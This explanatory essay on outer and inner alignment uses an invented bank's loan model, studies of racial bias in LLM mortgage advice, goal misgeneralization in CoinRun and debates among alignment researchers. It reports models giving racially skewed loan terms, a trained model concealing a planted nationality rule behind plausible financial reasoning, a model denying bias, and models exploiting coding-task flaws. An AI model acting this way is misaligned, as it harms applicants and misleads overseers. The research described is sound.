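The college's default rate resembles the postcode in the earlier example, except that no training process discovered it. According to the agreement, the model was a scorecard at the time, and people had chosen its variables and their weights because they expected them to predict default, so if the rate was a bad proxy, the mistake was in their choice.

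A college's default rate may help predict whether a particular graduate will repay, so it may not have been a bad proxy for repayment. The agreement contains no figures on this or on the size of the disparity. The allegation is about unequal effects on applicants, which even an accurate predictor can produce.

Another allegation is closer to Case A. Until 2018, Earnest's underwriters could override the model's recommendations, for example by giving better terms to someone with a job at a top law firm, and they had no written policy for doing so. The attorney general alleged that Earnest then designed a later model, for new student loans, at least partly to replicate its earlier refinancing decisions. If that is true, the later model learned from the company's past decisions, as the invented bank's model did. The agreement doesn't describe the training data in enough detail to check this.

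Under the settlement, Earnest has to stop using the college default rate, test its lending models every year for unfair effects, and keep each application's inputs and predictions along with the repayment history of any resulting loan. Those records would let someone check whether a score predicts repayment equally well for different groups. The attorney general alleged that Earnest had not previously tested its models for disparate impact.

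### When spending stood in for illness

The clearest example of a wrong label with solid evidence behind it comes from outside lending. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care. The algorithm predicted patients' costs, but the health systems wanted to find the patients in greatest need, which is the mismatch that Zanger-Tishler and colleagues examined.

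The algorithm used cost as a proxy for illness because sick people usually cost more to treat. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care. Although the algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, Black patients had more chronic illnesses at the same predicted cost, so a Black patient had to be sicker than a White one to qualify for extra help.

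Obermeyer and colleagues could show that the label was at fault because they had the patients' medical records as well as their bills. They trained new models on the same data, changing only what the models had to predict. Black patients made up about 14% of the highest-risk group when the label was cost, and about 27% when it was the number of active chronic conditions.

### Language models as underwriters

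Engineers built the models above to predict one thing. A general-purpose language model can also give an opinion on a loan application without having been trained on a bank's files, and how it treats an applicant's race comes from its general training.

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, made six versions of each of 1,000 real mortgage applications from 2022. Their main test used GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model. The versions differed only in the applicant's stated race, Black or white, and credit score, 640, 715 or 790, so a consistent difference between Black and white applicants with the same score had to come from the stated race. This is much stronger evidence than a comparison of different people, where the groups may also differ in risk.

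GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. Both gaps were larger for weak applications. At a credit score of 654, the approval gap was 13.3 percentage points and the interest rate gap was 0.47 points. On an average mortgage, that difference in interest would cost the borrower about $35,700 over 30 years.

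The researchers repeated the test on seven other models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, and all of them suggested higher interest rates for Black applicants. The approval results varied more, since Meta's two models approved almost everyone. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus refused to answer about a quarter of the prompts that described a Black applicant but almost none of those that described a white one. When it did answer, its approval gap was 9.8 points, larger than that of the smaller Claude 3 Sonnet. Greater capability evidently didn't remove the disparity in this family, though two models are too few to show a trend. All eight models date from April 2024 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

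A real lender would not normally tell the model an applicant's race, so Bowen and colleagues also tested names and cities that hint at it. The model recommended approval 1.3 percentage points less often for applicants with distinctively Black names, and the interest rates it recommended for them were 0.10 percentage points higher. When the prompt gave only a city, rates were 0.06 percentage points higher for the city with the largest share of Black residents in a state than for the one with the smallest, but approvals did not reliably differ. Names and cities can suggest wealth as well as race, so these results are harder to interpret than those from prompts that stated race.

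Race seems to have added only error to the model's suggested interest rates, rather than helping it estimate risk. The researchers looked at approved mortgages with known repayment records and found that Black and white borrowers fell behind at similar rates. Once they accounted for credit risk, the model's suggested interest rates showed no racial gap when it had no information about race, but were higher for Black borrowers when it did. In the platform loans that Coots and colleagues studied, by contrast, race did carry information about repayment. Since no one had given the model loan labels to copy, the error came from what it had learned more generally.

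The researchers then added the sentence "You should use no bias in making this decision" before each question. The approval gap disappeared, and the interest gap fell from 0.35 points to 0.14. Telling the model to comply with fair-lending laws removed only about 70% of the approval gap and 30% of the interest gap.

Cook and Kazinnik (2025), in *Social Group Bias in AI Finance*, suspect that instructions like this hide the bias without removing it. They tested five publicly downloadable models on 197 simulated mortgage applicants. In some prompts they replaced race with a university, either Howard, which is historically Black, or Brigham Young, where fewer than 1% of students identify as Black. The table gives the average extra interest for the Black applicant, or the Howard graduate, in basis points (hundredths of a percentage point).

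| Model | Credit score and race | Full financial profile and race | Full profile and university |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 59 | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 (70B) | 13 | 32 | 16 |
| Mistral v0.3 | 20 | 14 | 1 |
| Command R | −97 | 23 | 12 |
| Command R+ | 10 | 16 | 12 |

With a full profile, four of the five models had a larger racial gap than the 6.5 basis points an earlier study of human lending found after similar adjustments. The university results are less clear evidence about race because Brigham Young is also a Mormon university.

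Command R charged Black applicants almost a full percentage point less than white applicants when given only their credit scores, but 23 basis points more when given their finances. Mistral's answers also changed with the role it was given. With only a credit score, it charged Black applicants 31 basis points more than white ones as a "white loan officer" and 37 less as a "Black loan officer". With full profiles, it charged Black applicants more in both roles, by 14 and 7 basis points respectively. These models' treatment of race depends on the rest of the prompt, so "charge Black applicants more" is a poor description of what they learned, and a lender who tests a model with one prompt can't assume that the result will hold for another.

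Cook and Kazinnik also examined the models' internal computations. A language model processes a prompt in layers, each of which passes a long list of numbers to the next. If two prompts differ only in the applicant's race, the differences between these numbers indicate how the model represents race at each layer. The researchers found that the university names activated the same layers as an explicit mention of race. They then added numbers that shifted the model's internal representation in the opposite direction while it was deciding. This reduced the racial gap by a third on average, and by as much as 70%, without making the model worse overall.

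That is good evidence that the disparity depends on an internal representation of race, which a change to the model can weaken, but it doesn't show how the disparity arose. Cook and Kazinnik acknowledge that they can't cleanly separate prejudice in the training text from correlations the model inferred between race and credit. Their method also doesn't clearly work better than an instruction in the prompt. On average it left two-thirds of the gap, and the two teams used different models, so their percentages aren't directly comparable.

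### A rule the model never mentioned

American lenders must give rejected applicants the specific reasons for the refusal. One allegation against Earnest was that its employees had to pick these reasons from a menu that omitted some of the model's variables, such as the college default rate, and chose another reason when the real one was missing. Using a language model that writes out its reasoning may not solve this problem. When Bowen and colleagues asked GPT-4 Turbo whether it would discriminate in evaluating loan applications, it answered that it relied on objective criteria and took no account of personal characteristics.

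*Do models say what they learn?*, a write-up of preliminary research, describes a more controlled test. The researchers trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, a chat model with 7 billion parameters, on invented applications for a $5,000 loan. Each application gave the applicant's age, gender, education, occupation, nationality, income and expenses, with nationality unrelated to finances. In the main experiment, the correct answer was to approve every Canadian and reject every American.

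The prompt stated that the model's primary goal was to assess whether the applicant was likely to repay, and instructed it to write out its reasoning before making a recommendation. A correct recommendation earned up to 2 points, and following the format and giving a valid answer earned up to half a point each. The content of the reasoning earned no points. The model learned the rule within about 150 training steps, and on 2,000 new applications its recommendations followed nationality about 99.5% of the time. This is Case A with the wrong label planted on purpose. Every prompt stated the builders' supposed purpose, but the model still learned to do what earned the reward.

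The model never gave nationality as a reason and wrote about money instead. The words "Canadian" or "American" appeared in 43.9% of its answers, barely up from 42.8% before training, and usually only in a summary of the application. In one pair of applications, identical except for nationality, a 65-year-old man's expenses exceeded his income by $1,090. When he was Canadian, the model called this a minor concern that his stable job outweighed. When he was American, it called the same shortfall a sign of financial strain and added that he might soon retire.

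To test whether the model decided first and made up its reasons afterwards, the researchers took 1,200 answers that didn't mention nationality, kept the written reasoning, switched the nationality in the application and asked for a new recommendation. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. So the reasoning largely determined the decision, but nationality had already determined whether the reasoning would be generous or harsh. Someone who read only one assessment would find it plausible, because the bias is obvious only when the assessments for both nationalities are compared, which is also how Bowen and colleagues found the bias in their study.

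The researchers also planted rules based on gender, age, education, occupation or whether income exceeded expenses. The model learned nearly all of them but seldom cited the relevant fact, except for income, which a loan officer would naturally discuss. They argue that training can only reinforce reasoning the model already produces. If it never writes "approve because she is Canadian", that sentence can never earn a reward. Similarly, Clay and colleagues' smaller model could not learn a quotation it hardly ever produced.

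This result comes from a single chat model, whose earlier training may have discouraged it from citing nationality. Another language model judged whether its reasoning relied on the planted fact, and the researchers admit that reliance is hard to define, especially when the fact appears among several others. The rule was also so simple that the model didn't need to work anything out. Baker and colleagues (2025) found that models which had learned to exploit flaws in coding tasks typically did write the strategy down. It is unclear how complicated a learned behaviour can become before it has to appear in the model's reasoning.

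## Outer alignment, inner alignment and where the line falls

The Qwen loan model learned to judge applicants by nationality because the researchers rewarded it for doing so. A model can also learn the wrong rule even when every label in its training data is correct. Researchers call the first problem outer misalignment and the second inner misalignment.

Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) introduced the standard definitions in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Outer alignment means matching the training objective to the builders' intended goal. Inner alignment means matching the trained system's goal to the training objective, in cases where that system is itself an optimiser. Some writers use "outer alignment" loosely to mean matching the learned goal to the intended goal. The standard sense covers only the training objective, so a system can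 have the wrong goal even if its objective was outer aligned.

An optimiser, in this sense, searches through possible outputs or plans for ones that score well by some objective represented inside it. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle, but it isn't an optimiser, because its designer did the searching. Similarly, Hubinger and colleagues say that ordinary image classifiers, though optimised by training, generally don't optimise anything themselves. A network that runs its own search is called a mesa-optimiser ("mesa" is meant as the opposite of "meta") because it sits one level below the training process that produced it.

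"Risks from Learned Optimization" gives the example of an agent trained to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, the goals "reach a door" and "reach something red" give the same reward. If the agent later enters a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it may go to the doors or, just as skilfully, to the red objects.

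### Case C: every label is correct

The invented bank can have the same problem with a model that does no planning. Suppose the bank somehow knows the true outcome for all 1,000 applicants. As before, the 800 who repay have clean credit records and the 200 who default have patchy ones. By chance, all 800 repayers also earned a monthly salary that year, and none of the defaulters did. The rules "approve people with clean records" and "approve people with salaries" are then both right in all 1,000 cases.

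Next year 300 of the 1,000 applicants are self-employed, and 240 of those would repay. The salary rule refuses all 300, so it is wrong about 240 of them. Even if it is right about everyone else, it is correct in only 760 cases. Approving everyone would be correct in 800, assuming the other 700 applicants repay at the usual rate of 80%.

| Rule | Right in the training year | Right in the next year |
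|---|---|---|
| Approve clean records | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Approve salaries | 1,000 | 760 |
| Approve everyone | 800 | 800 |

The first two rules would both score perfectly on held-out files from the training year. What determines which one the model learns?

A simple model could record each column as +1 or −1, multiply each by its own weight, add the results and approve the loan if the total is positive. Both weights start at zero and, as in the ice-cream example, each training step changes a weight in proportion to the number in its column. Because the two columns always agree in the training data, the weights stay equal, at some value w. A self-employed applicant with a clean record then gets +w for the record and −w for the missing salary, so the total is zero, which indicates neither approval nor rejection.

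Now suppose the engineers had recorded salary as +2 or −2. The salary weight grows twice as fast and multiplies a number twice as large, so salary counts four times as much as the credit record. The same applicant gets w − 4w = −3w, and the model refuses the loan. If the engineers had doubled the credit record instead, the model would approve it. All three versions classify the 1,000 training files perfectly, and they differ only in the units the engineers chose for the two columns.

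Researchers call tendencies like this inductive biases. They come from the model's design and training method, and they determine which rule the model learns when several fit the data equally well. In a large network, engineers can't work them out on paper this way.

### An agent that ran past the coin

The classic experiment used CoinRun, a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

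They called this goal misgeneralization. The agent kept its abilities in the new levels but used them to pursue a goal that had matched the reward only in training. The goal "head for the wall" would also explain its behaviour, but further tests gave more support to "move right".

The raw score can hide this failure, because an agent that ignores the coin often runs into it anyway. The paper *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the same way got the coin in 59% of the new levels, compared with 55.5% for a baseline agent. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh and Nguyen, 2024) found evidence that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin. The study also let the agent ask a supervisor for help in unfamiliar situations. This improved its performance, but when the decision to ask depended on the agent's internal state, it asked only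 after it had made a mistake. Similarly, a loan model that had learned only the salary rule would refuse a self-employed applicant as confidently as anyone else without a salary, so the bank couldn't rely on the model to flag the cases it gets wrong.

Adding a few varied examples to the training data can greatly improve what a system learns. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. For the bank, 2% would be 20 self-employed applicants in 1,000. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), a replication, found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to cope with coins anywhere. But how much variation is needed depends on the task. In a maze where the agent had to find a piece of cheese in the top right corner, Langosco and colleagues had to spread the cheese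 over quite a large area before the agent stopped relying on location.

Another of their agents learned to reach a yellow diagonal line. When they gave it a choice between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, it went for the gem 89% of the time. "Reach yellow things" and "reach diagonal lines" fit the training data equally well, so whether the agent made a mistake depends entirely on which goal the builders intended.

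Langosco and colleagues expect a system to learn a proxy when the proxy is easier to learn than the intended goal, for instance because it relies on simpler features or brings more frequent rewards. In Case C, "has a salary" is a single yes or no, whereas a real credit history is a long list of accounts and dates, so the salary rule might well be easier to learn.

The reward leaves even more undetermined in a language model, because rewarding the final answer places few limits on the text before it. In the Qwen experiment, the labels rewarded decisions based on nationality. Qwen wrote about the applicant's finances, but it would have earned the same reward for openly giving nationality as its reason. The experiment therefore combined an outer alignment failure in the labels with a choice the reward left open about which reason to state.

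### Is missing data an outer or an inner fault?

Case A, where the label was the officers' decision, is a clear outer alignment failure because the objective gave the postcode rule 800 points and the intended rule 700. Better training on that objective would have made the model more biased. The problem in Case C is that the intended rule and another rule both get full marks.

Case C is harder to classify. Training always applies the instruction "match repayment" to particular files. If those files count as part of the objective, the bank chose an objective that didn't separate having a salary from being able to repay, and the fault looks like one of outer alignment. If the objective is only the instruction, there was nothing wrong with it, and the fault looks like one of inner alignment.

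Hubinger's later essay, *Clarifying inner alignment terminology*, takes the second view. It calls an objective outer aligned if every model that performed optimally on it, given perfect training and infinite data, would have a goal acceptable to people. Case A fails this test because infinitely many decisions by the same officers would contain the same prejudice. Case C passes because unlimited files would eventually include self-employed people who repay.

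Case B, where the label was repayment but only approved applicants had one, is hard to classify. Even unlimited records from the same officers would never include a defaulter in South. Hubinger specifies that the model must have the best possible loss on every case it is ever given, which would include the people the officers refused. But someone who never got a loan has no repayment record, so there may be no loss to calculate for them.

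Richard Ngo's *Outer vs inner misalignment* offers three ways to draw the line. The simplest is to take a competent system's misbehaviour in a new situation and score it by the original reward. A high score means the reward was wrong and the failure is outer, while a low score means the failure is inner. This works well for CoinRun, because anyone can see whether the agent touched the coin. The table applies both tests to the rules from the three loan cases.

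| Case and learned rule | Score by the original objective next year | Would unlimited data correct it? | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: approve North, refuse South | High, since it still matches the officers (outer) | No (outer) | Use a different label |
| B: everyone in South repays | Low, since some borrowers default (inner) | Only if the data cover refused applicants | Lend to some applicants the officers would refuse |
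| C: approve salaries | Low, since it refuses people who would repay (inner) | Yes (not outer) | Add self-employed applicants |

It can be hard to score new behaviour by the old reward, because the old reward may have no clear meaning in the new situation. Suppose the bank's computer labels a loan "repaid" if the borrower never missed a monthly payment. In the training year, everyone who never missed a payment also repaid in full, and everyone else defaulted. Then farmers, who pay once a year after the harvest, start to apply. A model that refuses them does very well if the objective was "no missed monthly payments" and badly if it was "repaid in full". Nobody had to choose between these objectives during training. Ngo makes the general point that a large change leaves many reasonable ways to extend a reward function, even when the reward comes from human evaluators, and this blurs the distinction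 between outer and inner alignment where it matters most.

He therefore refines the distinction by asking what caused the misbehaviour. If correcting a few training rewards would have prevented it, the failure is outer. If the system's inductive biases were so strong that almost no change to the rewards would have helped, the failure is inner. This avoids the problem with the farmers but doesn't settle Case C. Twenty extra files might fix the model, which suggests an outer failure, yet none of the existing labels needs correcting.

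Ngo's second framing concerns the outcomes a system internally represents and values. His third, which he presents as fairly speculative, covers systems that keep learning after release. A failure is outer if new feedback would quickly have changed the system's goal, because the builders could have steered it with better feedback. If the goal resists feedback, they have to look elsewhere for the cause. Case C shows why the quality of that feedback matters. A bank that retrains its model every month gets no repayment records from self-employed people as long as the model refuses them all, so the salary rule can persist indefinitely unless the bank approves a few of them at random.

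For the bank, the last column of the table is more useful than the labels "outer" and "inner". Relabelling the files would not fix Case C, and Case A would remain even if the bank added more files of the same kind. Case C is easy to repair once somebody notices that the self-employed are missing.

### Systems without goals

By the strict definition, none of the loan models can be inner misaligned. A model that adds up weighted columns doesn't perform a search, so it has no internal objective to compare with the training objective. Hubinger's later essay uses "objective robustness" for the wider problem. A system is objective robust if the goal its behaviour appears to serve remains acceptable by the standard of its training objective. Inner alignment is one part of this and applies only to mesa-optimisers. The salary model fails at objective robustness, but inner alignment doesn't apply to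 it.

Ngo's second framing leads to a similar result, since a system that has learned no goals is neither aligned nor misaligned under it. Langosco and colleagues avoid the question of what is inside a system by defining goal misgeneralization through behaviour. Write τ for a sequence of situations and actions. A system's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average,

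$$p_{\mathrm{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\mathrm{dev}}(\tau)$$

where the left side is the probability of that behaviour from an agent pursuing some goal or other, and the right side is its probability from a device with no goal. An agent that runs neatly past a coin to the end of every level looks like an agent with a goal. One that keeps falling into pits does not, and has simply failed to carry its skills over.

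Both probabilities depend on what Langosco and colleagues assume beforehand about which goals and devices are likely, and they computed the probabilities explicitly only for a small grid world. They also warn that failures of goal are hard to separate from failures of ability in supervised learning, which includes the loan model. We could describe the salary model as competently pursuing the wrong target or as bad at predicting repayment by the self-employed, and we would expect the same 240 mistakes either way.

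The behavioural terms are safer to use for language models because they apply whether or not the model runs an internal search. Ngo pointed out that nobody knew whether GPT-3, an early large language model, internally estimated the value of different outcomes of a conversation. A researcher needs evidence about how a language model computes its answers, as well as examples of bad answers, to call it inner misaligned in the strict sense.

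### Does the split make the problem harder?

Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, thinks the distinction has led people to attempt something much harder than they need to. In *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, he describes a plan that often goes with it: write a score that captures what people want, train the system on that score, and make that score the system's only goal. He argues that every step is either needlessly difficult or unnecessary.

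Suppose people want diamonds, and the score is a clever judge's estimate of how many diamonds a plan will produce. A system that cares only about the score has a reason to look for plans that the judge overrates, so the judge has to be right about every plan the system can think of. Turner is 95% confident that scores of this kind will always have errors for a superintelligent system to exploit. He would rather aim for a system that cares about diamonds themselves, because it would have no reason to fool the judge.

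In his view, the score doesn't have to describe the goal, because its purpose is to shape the network. For example, a trainer who wants a dog to stand on its hind legs may start by giving it a treat for lifting its front paws, which is a useful step toward the goal but not the goal itself.

Turner also argues that people don't get their values by inner alignment. The brain has reward circuitry, but a soldier who throws himself on a grenade to save his friends isn't maximising the output of that circuitry. If inner alignment means adopting the reward as one's goal, then human values are inner alignment failures, and they are the only human-compatible values anyone has seen arise. Turner guesses that this is worth about one bit of evidence, enough to double the odds against the inner/outer approach.

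The loan example supports his point about the score. In Case A, the model learned the intended rule from the officers' biased decisions once the bank had deleted every trace of the district. In Case C, the label was correct, but the model could still learn the wrong rule. A correct label is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the model to learn the intended rule, although the wrong label worked in Case A only because of which columns happened to remain.

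Hubinger has conceded part of the criticism. In a passage Turner quotes, he says the "biggest mistake" in the terminology was assuming that builders should first look for an aligned loss function and then aim for a model that optimises it. He has since used a looser version, which Turner illustrates with a person who watches an agent through a window and rewards it for reaching gold coins. A fake picture in the window would fool this person, but that doesn't matter if the agent has come to care about gold coins. Turner objects less to this version. But in Turner's account of Hubinger's view, which Hubinger called reasonable, builders would in practice need more rewards to rule out silver coins, and perhaps to discourage deception.

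In reply to a draft, Paul Christiano said that the score needn't capture people's wishes exactly. In his view, it is enough for the two to correlate in the situations the system can reach, so that the system can't predict where they will differ. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, compares talk of systems "optimising reward" to Newtonian mechanics, an approximation that people should use knowing that it is one. Turner accepts this for chess, where a program can check who won.

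The main weakness of Turner's position is that he can't yet say which rewards would produce which values. He admits this, and calls it the bottleneck in solving alignment. If builders can't put a goal into a system by writing it into the score, they may have less control over the result than they would on the older view, which would make alignment harder. His argument is a stronger case against demanding a perfect score than for optimism. People can also use the terms "outer alignment" and "inner alignment" without accepting the plan he attacks, as names for two ways in which training goes wrong. Whichever plan the bank follows, a remedy for one loan case may not help with another.

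### Training on the right weights and doing worse

In *Misaligned by Design*, Autor, Caplin and colleagues (2025) found that a score can match people's wishes exactly and still be the wrong one to train on. They studied classifiers for tasks in which some errors are much worse than others. If a missed case of pneumonia is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, engineers often weight pneumonia cases 99 times as heavily in the loss, so that training reflects the doctors' priorities. The alternative is to train with an ordinary loss, get plain probabilities, and apply the weights afterwards.

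With two possible diagnoses, the adjustment afterwards is

$$p = \frac{99q}{99q + (1-q)}$$

where q is the model's plain probability of pneumonia and p is the weighted prediction. A q of 1% becomes 50%, so anything above 1% counts as pneumonia. A q of 5% becomes 84%, and a q of 50% becomes 99%.

If the model could learn perfectly, the two methods would give the same answers. They might differ when it can't, because weighting changes how much learning a distinction reduces the loss. In ordinary training, a model that learns to tell a patient with a 5% chance of pneumonia from one with a 50% chance can change its answer for the second from 5% to 50%, and its loss falls noticeably. In weighted training, the best answers for these patients are 84% and 99%, so learning the difference reduces the loss much less. Autor and colleagues conclude that the weights correctly make the model err towards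 predicting pneumonia, but weaken the training signal for learning what pneumonia looks like.

They tested this on chest X-rays and on standard sets of small photographs, giving one class 99 times the weight of the others and training each model five times. The table shows the average loss (lower is better) and the average utility (higher is better), which measures the value of the final classifications. Both use the 99-to-1 weights.

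| Heavily weighted class | Loss, weights in training | Loss, weights afterwards | Utility, weights in training | Utility, weights afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia | 0.805 | 0.749 | 0.292 | 0.309 |
| Enlarged heart | 0.401 | 0.383 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| Infiltration | 0.214 | 0.211 | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Collapsed lung | 0.370 | 0.347 | 0.355 | 0.363 |
| Cats (10 classes) | 0.033 | 0.024 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
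| Maple trees (100 classes) | 0.188 | 0.159 | 0.960 | 0.969 |

Applying the weights after training gave a lower weighted loss every time than training with them, even though the models trained with them had been trained on that loss. The gains in decisions were smaller, and there were none for two of the lung and heart conditions. Models that trained without the weights and got no adjustment afterwards had a significantly higher weighted loss than models that trained with them. Autor and colleagues published the study as a working paper, without peer review, and it covers only classifiers used on the same kinds of images they trained on.

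The result doesn't fit neatly into either outer or inner misalignment. The objective expressed what the humans wanted, so it was outer aligned. The models met no new situations, so this wasn't goal misgeneralization, and Autor and colleagues don't claim that the models are mesa-optimisers. The models learned less than they could have. The paper uses "external alignment" for the whole gap between the human's goal and the finished system's decisions, much like the loose use of "outer alignment". It uses "inner" for turning probabilities into predictions and "outer" for learning the probabilities, which is not what Hubinger and colleagues meant by those terms.

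The finding supports Turner's claim that the best score to train on need not look like the goal. But it doesn't show that builders can do without a precise statement of the goal, because someone still has to supply the 99. Similarly, a bank that earns £100 on a repaid loan and loses £1,000 on a default can train a model to estimate plain probabilities of default, then approve anyone whose probability is below one in eleven. It still has to know what a default costs before it can set that threshold.

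## What the builders intend, and whether knowing it is enough

A bank that knows what a default costs still has to decide whom it wants to lend to. In the earlier cases, "approve people who will repay" was clear enough, because a clean credit record identified those people with certainty. Real records show only how likely someone is to repay, so lenders with quite different aims could describe their policies in those words.

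### Who counts as someone who will repay?

Suppose a repaid loan earns the bank £100 and a default costs it £600. If an applicant has an 80% chance of repaying, the expected value of the loan in pounds is

$$0.8 \times 100 - 0.2 \times 600 = -40$$

With these figures, a loan makes money on average only if the chance of repayment is above six-sevenths, or about 86%. Four out of five people like this applicant repay, so a lender that wants profit refuses the applicant, while a lender that exists to serve anyone likely to repay accepts.

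Now suppose 1,000 people apply, of whom 400 have a 95% chance of repaying, 400 have an 80% chance and 200 have a 50% chance. On average 800 of them would repay, as in the earlier examples.

| Policy | Loans | Repaid | Defaults | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make the most profit | 400 | 380 | 20 | £26,000 |
| Serve anyone more likely than not to repay | 800 | 700 | 100 | £10,000 |
| Turn away nobody who would repay | 1,000 | 800 | 200 | −£40,000 |

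All three policies could use the same model, with perfectly accurate probabilities. The most profitable policy refuses 420 people who would have repaid, and whether that is a mistake depends on the lender's purpose. The bank could also charge the middle group more. If it earned £150 on each repaid loan, it would break even on that group, provided the higher price didn't cause more defaults. The instruction "Approve people who will repay" also doesn't specify whether the bank should do this.

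The law narrows the choice. A lender may not use gender, even where doing so would correct an error, as it would have for the platform loans. Suppose the bank's model estimates a woman's chance of repaying at 84% without her gender as an input and 87% with it. The loan's expected value is −£12 on the first estimate and +£9 on the second, so the law leads the bank to refuse a loan it would otherwise make. The lawful goal is to make as much profit as possible without using certain facts. Training for profit alone would favour a model that infers those facts from other columns.

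### Six things "intended" could mean

The managers might hope to avoid these questions by asking for a system that does what they intend. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes six things a system could align with: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

A model that followed the bank's instruction literally might lend only to people who already had the full amount in savings, since hardly anyone else is certain to repay. A good employee would know that the managers didn't mean this, and most researchers want AI systems to understand intentions in the same way. But Gabriel notes, drawing on the philosopher Michael Bratman, that intentions are usually partial plans that people fill in later. If the managers never thought about applicants with an 80% chance of repaying,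 they have no intention about those applicants for the system to discover.

The system could instead infer what the bank prefers from what its officers do. They refused 250 people in South who would have repaid, perhaps because they disliked people from South or perhaps because they wrongly believed that people there default. Both explanations fit their decisions. Preferences inferred from behaviour, called revealed preferences, are generally ambiguous in this way, because many goals fit any behaviour and choosing between them takes controversial assumptions about how rational people are. Gabriel also asks why revealed preferences should have any authority, given that people choose things that harm them, and some want to harm others. People also lower their expectations to suit their circumstances. Residents of South who expect a refusal may stop applying, and a system could wrongly conclude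 that they don't want loans. In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024), Gabriel and colleagues describe an emerging consensus that revealed preferences are not enough, though developers still rely heavily on them, for example by giving users what their clicks suggest they want.

Informed preferences are what people would want if they were rational and knew the facts. Officers who had refused loans in South because of a false belief about it would start lending there once they saw the true repayment rate, but those who disliked South would keep refusing. As David Hume argued, good reasoning and full information are compatible with any aim.

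A system could also pursue what is objectively good for people, but then it matters which people. Suppose a borrower gains £200 from a loan they repay and loses £2,000 if they default. If the chance of repayment is 90%, the bank expects to gain £30 and the borrower expects to lose £20, even though the borrower may want the loan. And as Gabriel points out, an action can be in someone's interest without being permissible; stealing, for example, might be in the bank's interest.

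Gabriel favours values, meaning principles about what the system morally ought to do. Principles can combine several of the other options, for instance by letting a lender choose its own cutoff within rules that protect applicants. Somebody still has to choose the principles, and reasonable people disagree about morality. Programming in one moral theory would impose it on everyone else, so he looks for principles, such as human rights, that people could accept for different reasons. For the bank, such principles would presumably rule out refusing people loans because of where they live, but they might leave the cutoff open.

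Gabriel doubts that philosophers can leave this question until engineers have learned to give a system any goal they like, since the training method may affect which values a system can take on. Reinforcement learning maximises a number, which suits the goal of making the most profit better than it suits a right that no amount of profit can outweigh. If the bank deducted £1,000 from its model's training score for every decision that depended on gender, the model could still learn to make those decisions whenever they earned more than £1,000.

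### Whose intention counts

A lending model affects at least the firm that builds it, the bank that runs it and the people who apply for loans. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) separate two questions that earlier definitions of alignment often treated as one. A system is directly aligned if its goals are consistent with those of its operator, their word for whoever creates, runs and controls it. It is socially aligned if its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

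In one of their examples, Mark builds a recommendation system that maximises the time people spend on a social network, and it increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, direct alignment has failed because he gave the system too narrow a goal. If he doesn't care, the system is doing what he wants, and the failure is one of social alignment. The same distinction applies to the bank's postcode model. If the managers wanted to lend to everyone creditworthy, they have a direct alignment problem. If they are happy to exclude applicants from South, the model does what they want but harms those applicants.

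Economists call such harms externalities, meaning effects on people who neither agreed to them nor received compensation. Korinek and Balwit count unfair discrimination against loan applicants among them. They want operators to weigh these effects as society would, not to eliminate every externality. One way to do this is to use a social welfare function, which gives each outcome a score. For the borrower with a 90% chance of repaying, the bank's £30 gain minus the borrower's £20 loss is £10, so approving the loan scores higher than refusing it under a function that counts every pound equally. If the borrower is the worst-off person, refusing scores higher under a function that counts only the effect on that person.

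Society may have no consistent ranking of options. Korinek and Balwit cite the Marquis de Condorcet's discovery, published in 1785, that majority votes can form a cycle. Suppose three people vote on whether the bank should use a strict cutoff, a lenient one at the usual price, or a lenient one at a higher price that covers the extra defaults.

| Voter | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
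| A saver who wants the bank to be safe | Strict | Lenient, higher price | Lenient, usual price |
| Someone who thinks expensive loans trap people | Lenient, usual price | Strict | Lenient, higher price |
| Someone who wants wide access to credit, paid for by borrowers | Lenient, higher price | Lenient, usual price | Strict |

By two votes to one, strict beats lenient at a higher price, which beats lenient at the usual price, which beats strict, so none of them beats both of the others. Korinek and Balwit therefore require only that a socially aligned system not contradict the rankings on which society broadly agrees. That would rule out the postcode model if people agree that lenders shouldn't discriminate, but it wouldn't decide between the three options. In some such cases society may agree to let the lender choose, and in others people need laws or politics to settle the conflict.

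A company's workers, shareholders and suppliers also form a small society, so a system that serves all of them is socially aligned at the company level, even if it harms everyone else. An essay published by Social Europe in 2026 raises this worry about the AI industry. After a series of security breaches by AI agents, industry leaders had called for a slower pace because their systems might become powerful and misaligned. The essay asks "Which humans? Whose objectives?", since the leaders' interests differ from those of American workers and of people in poorer countries. It rightly treats this as a separate problem from preventing rogue AI, because better training could make a system follow a company's goals exactly without improving those goals.

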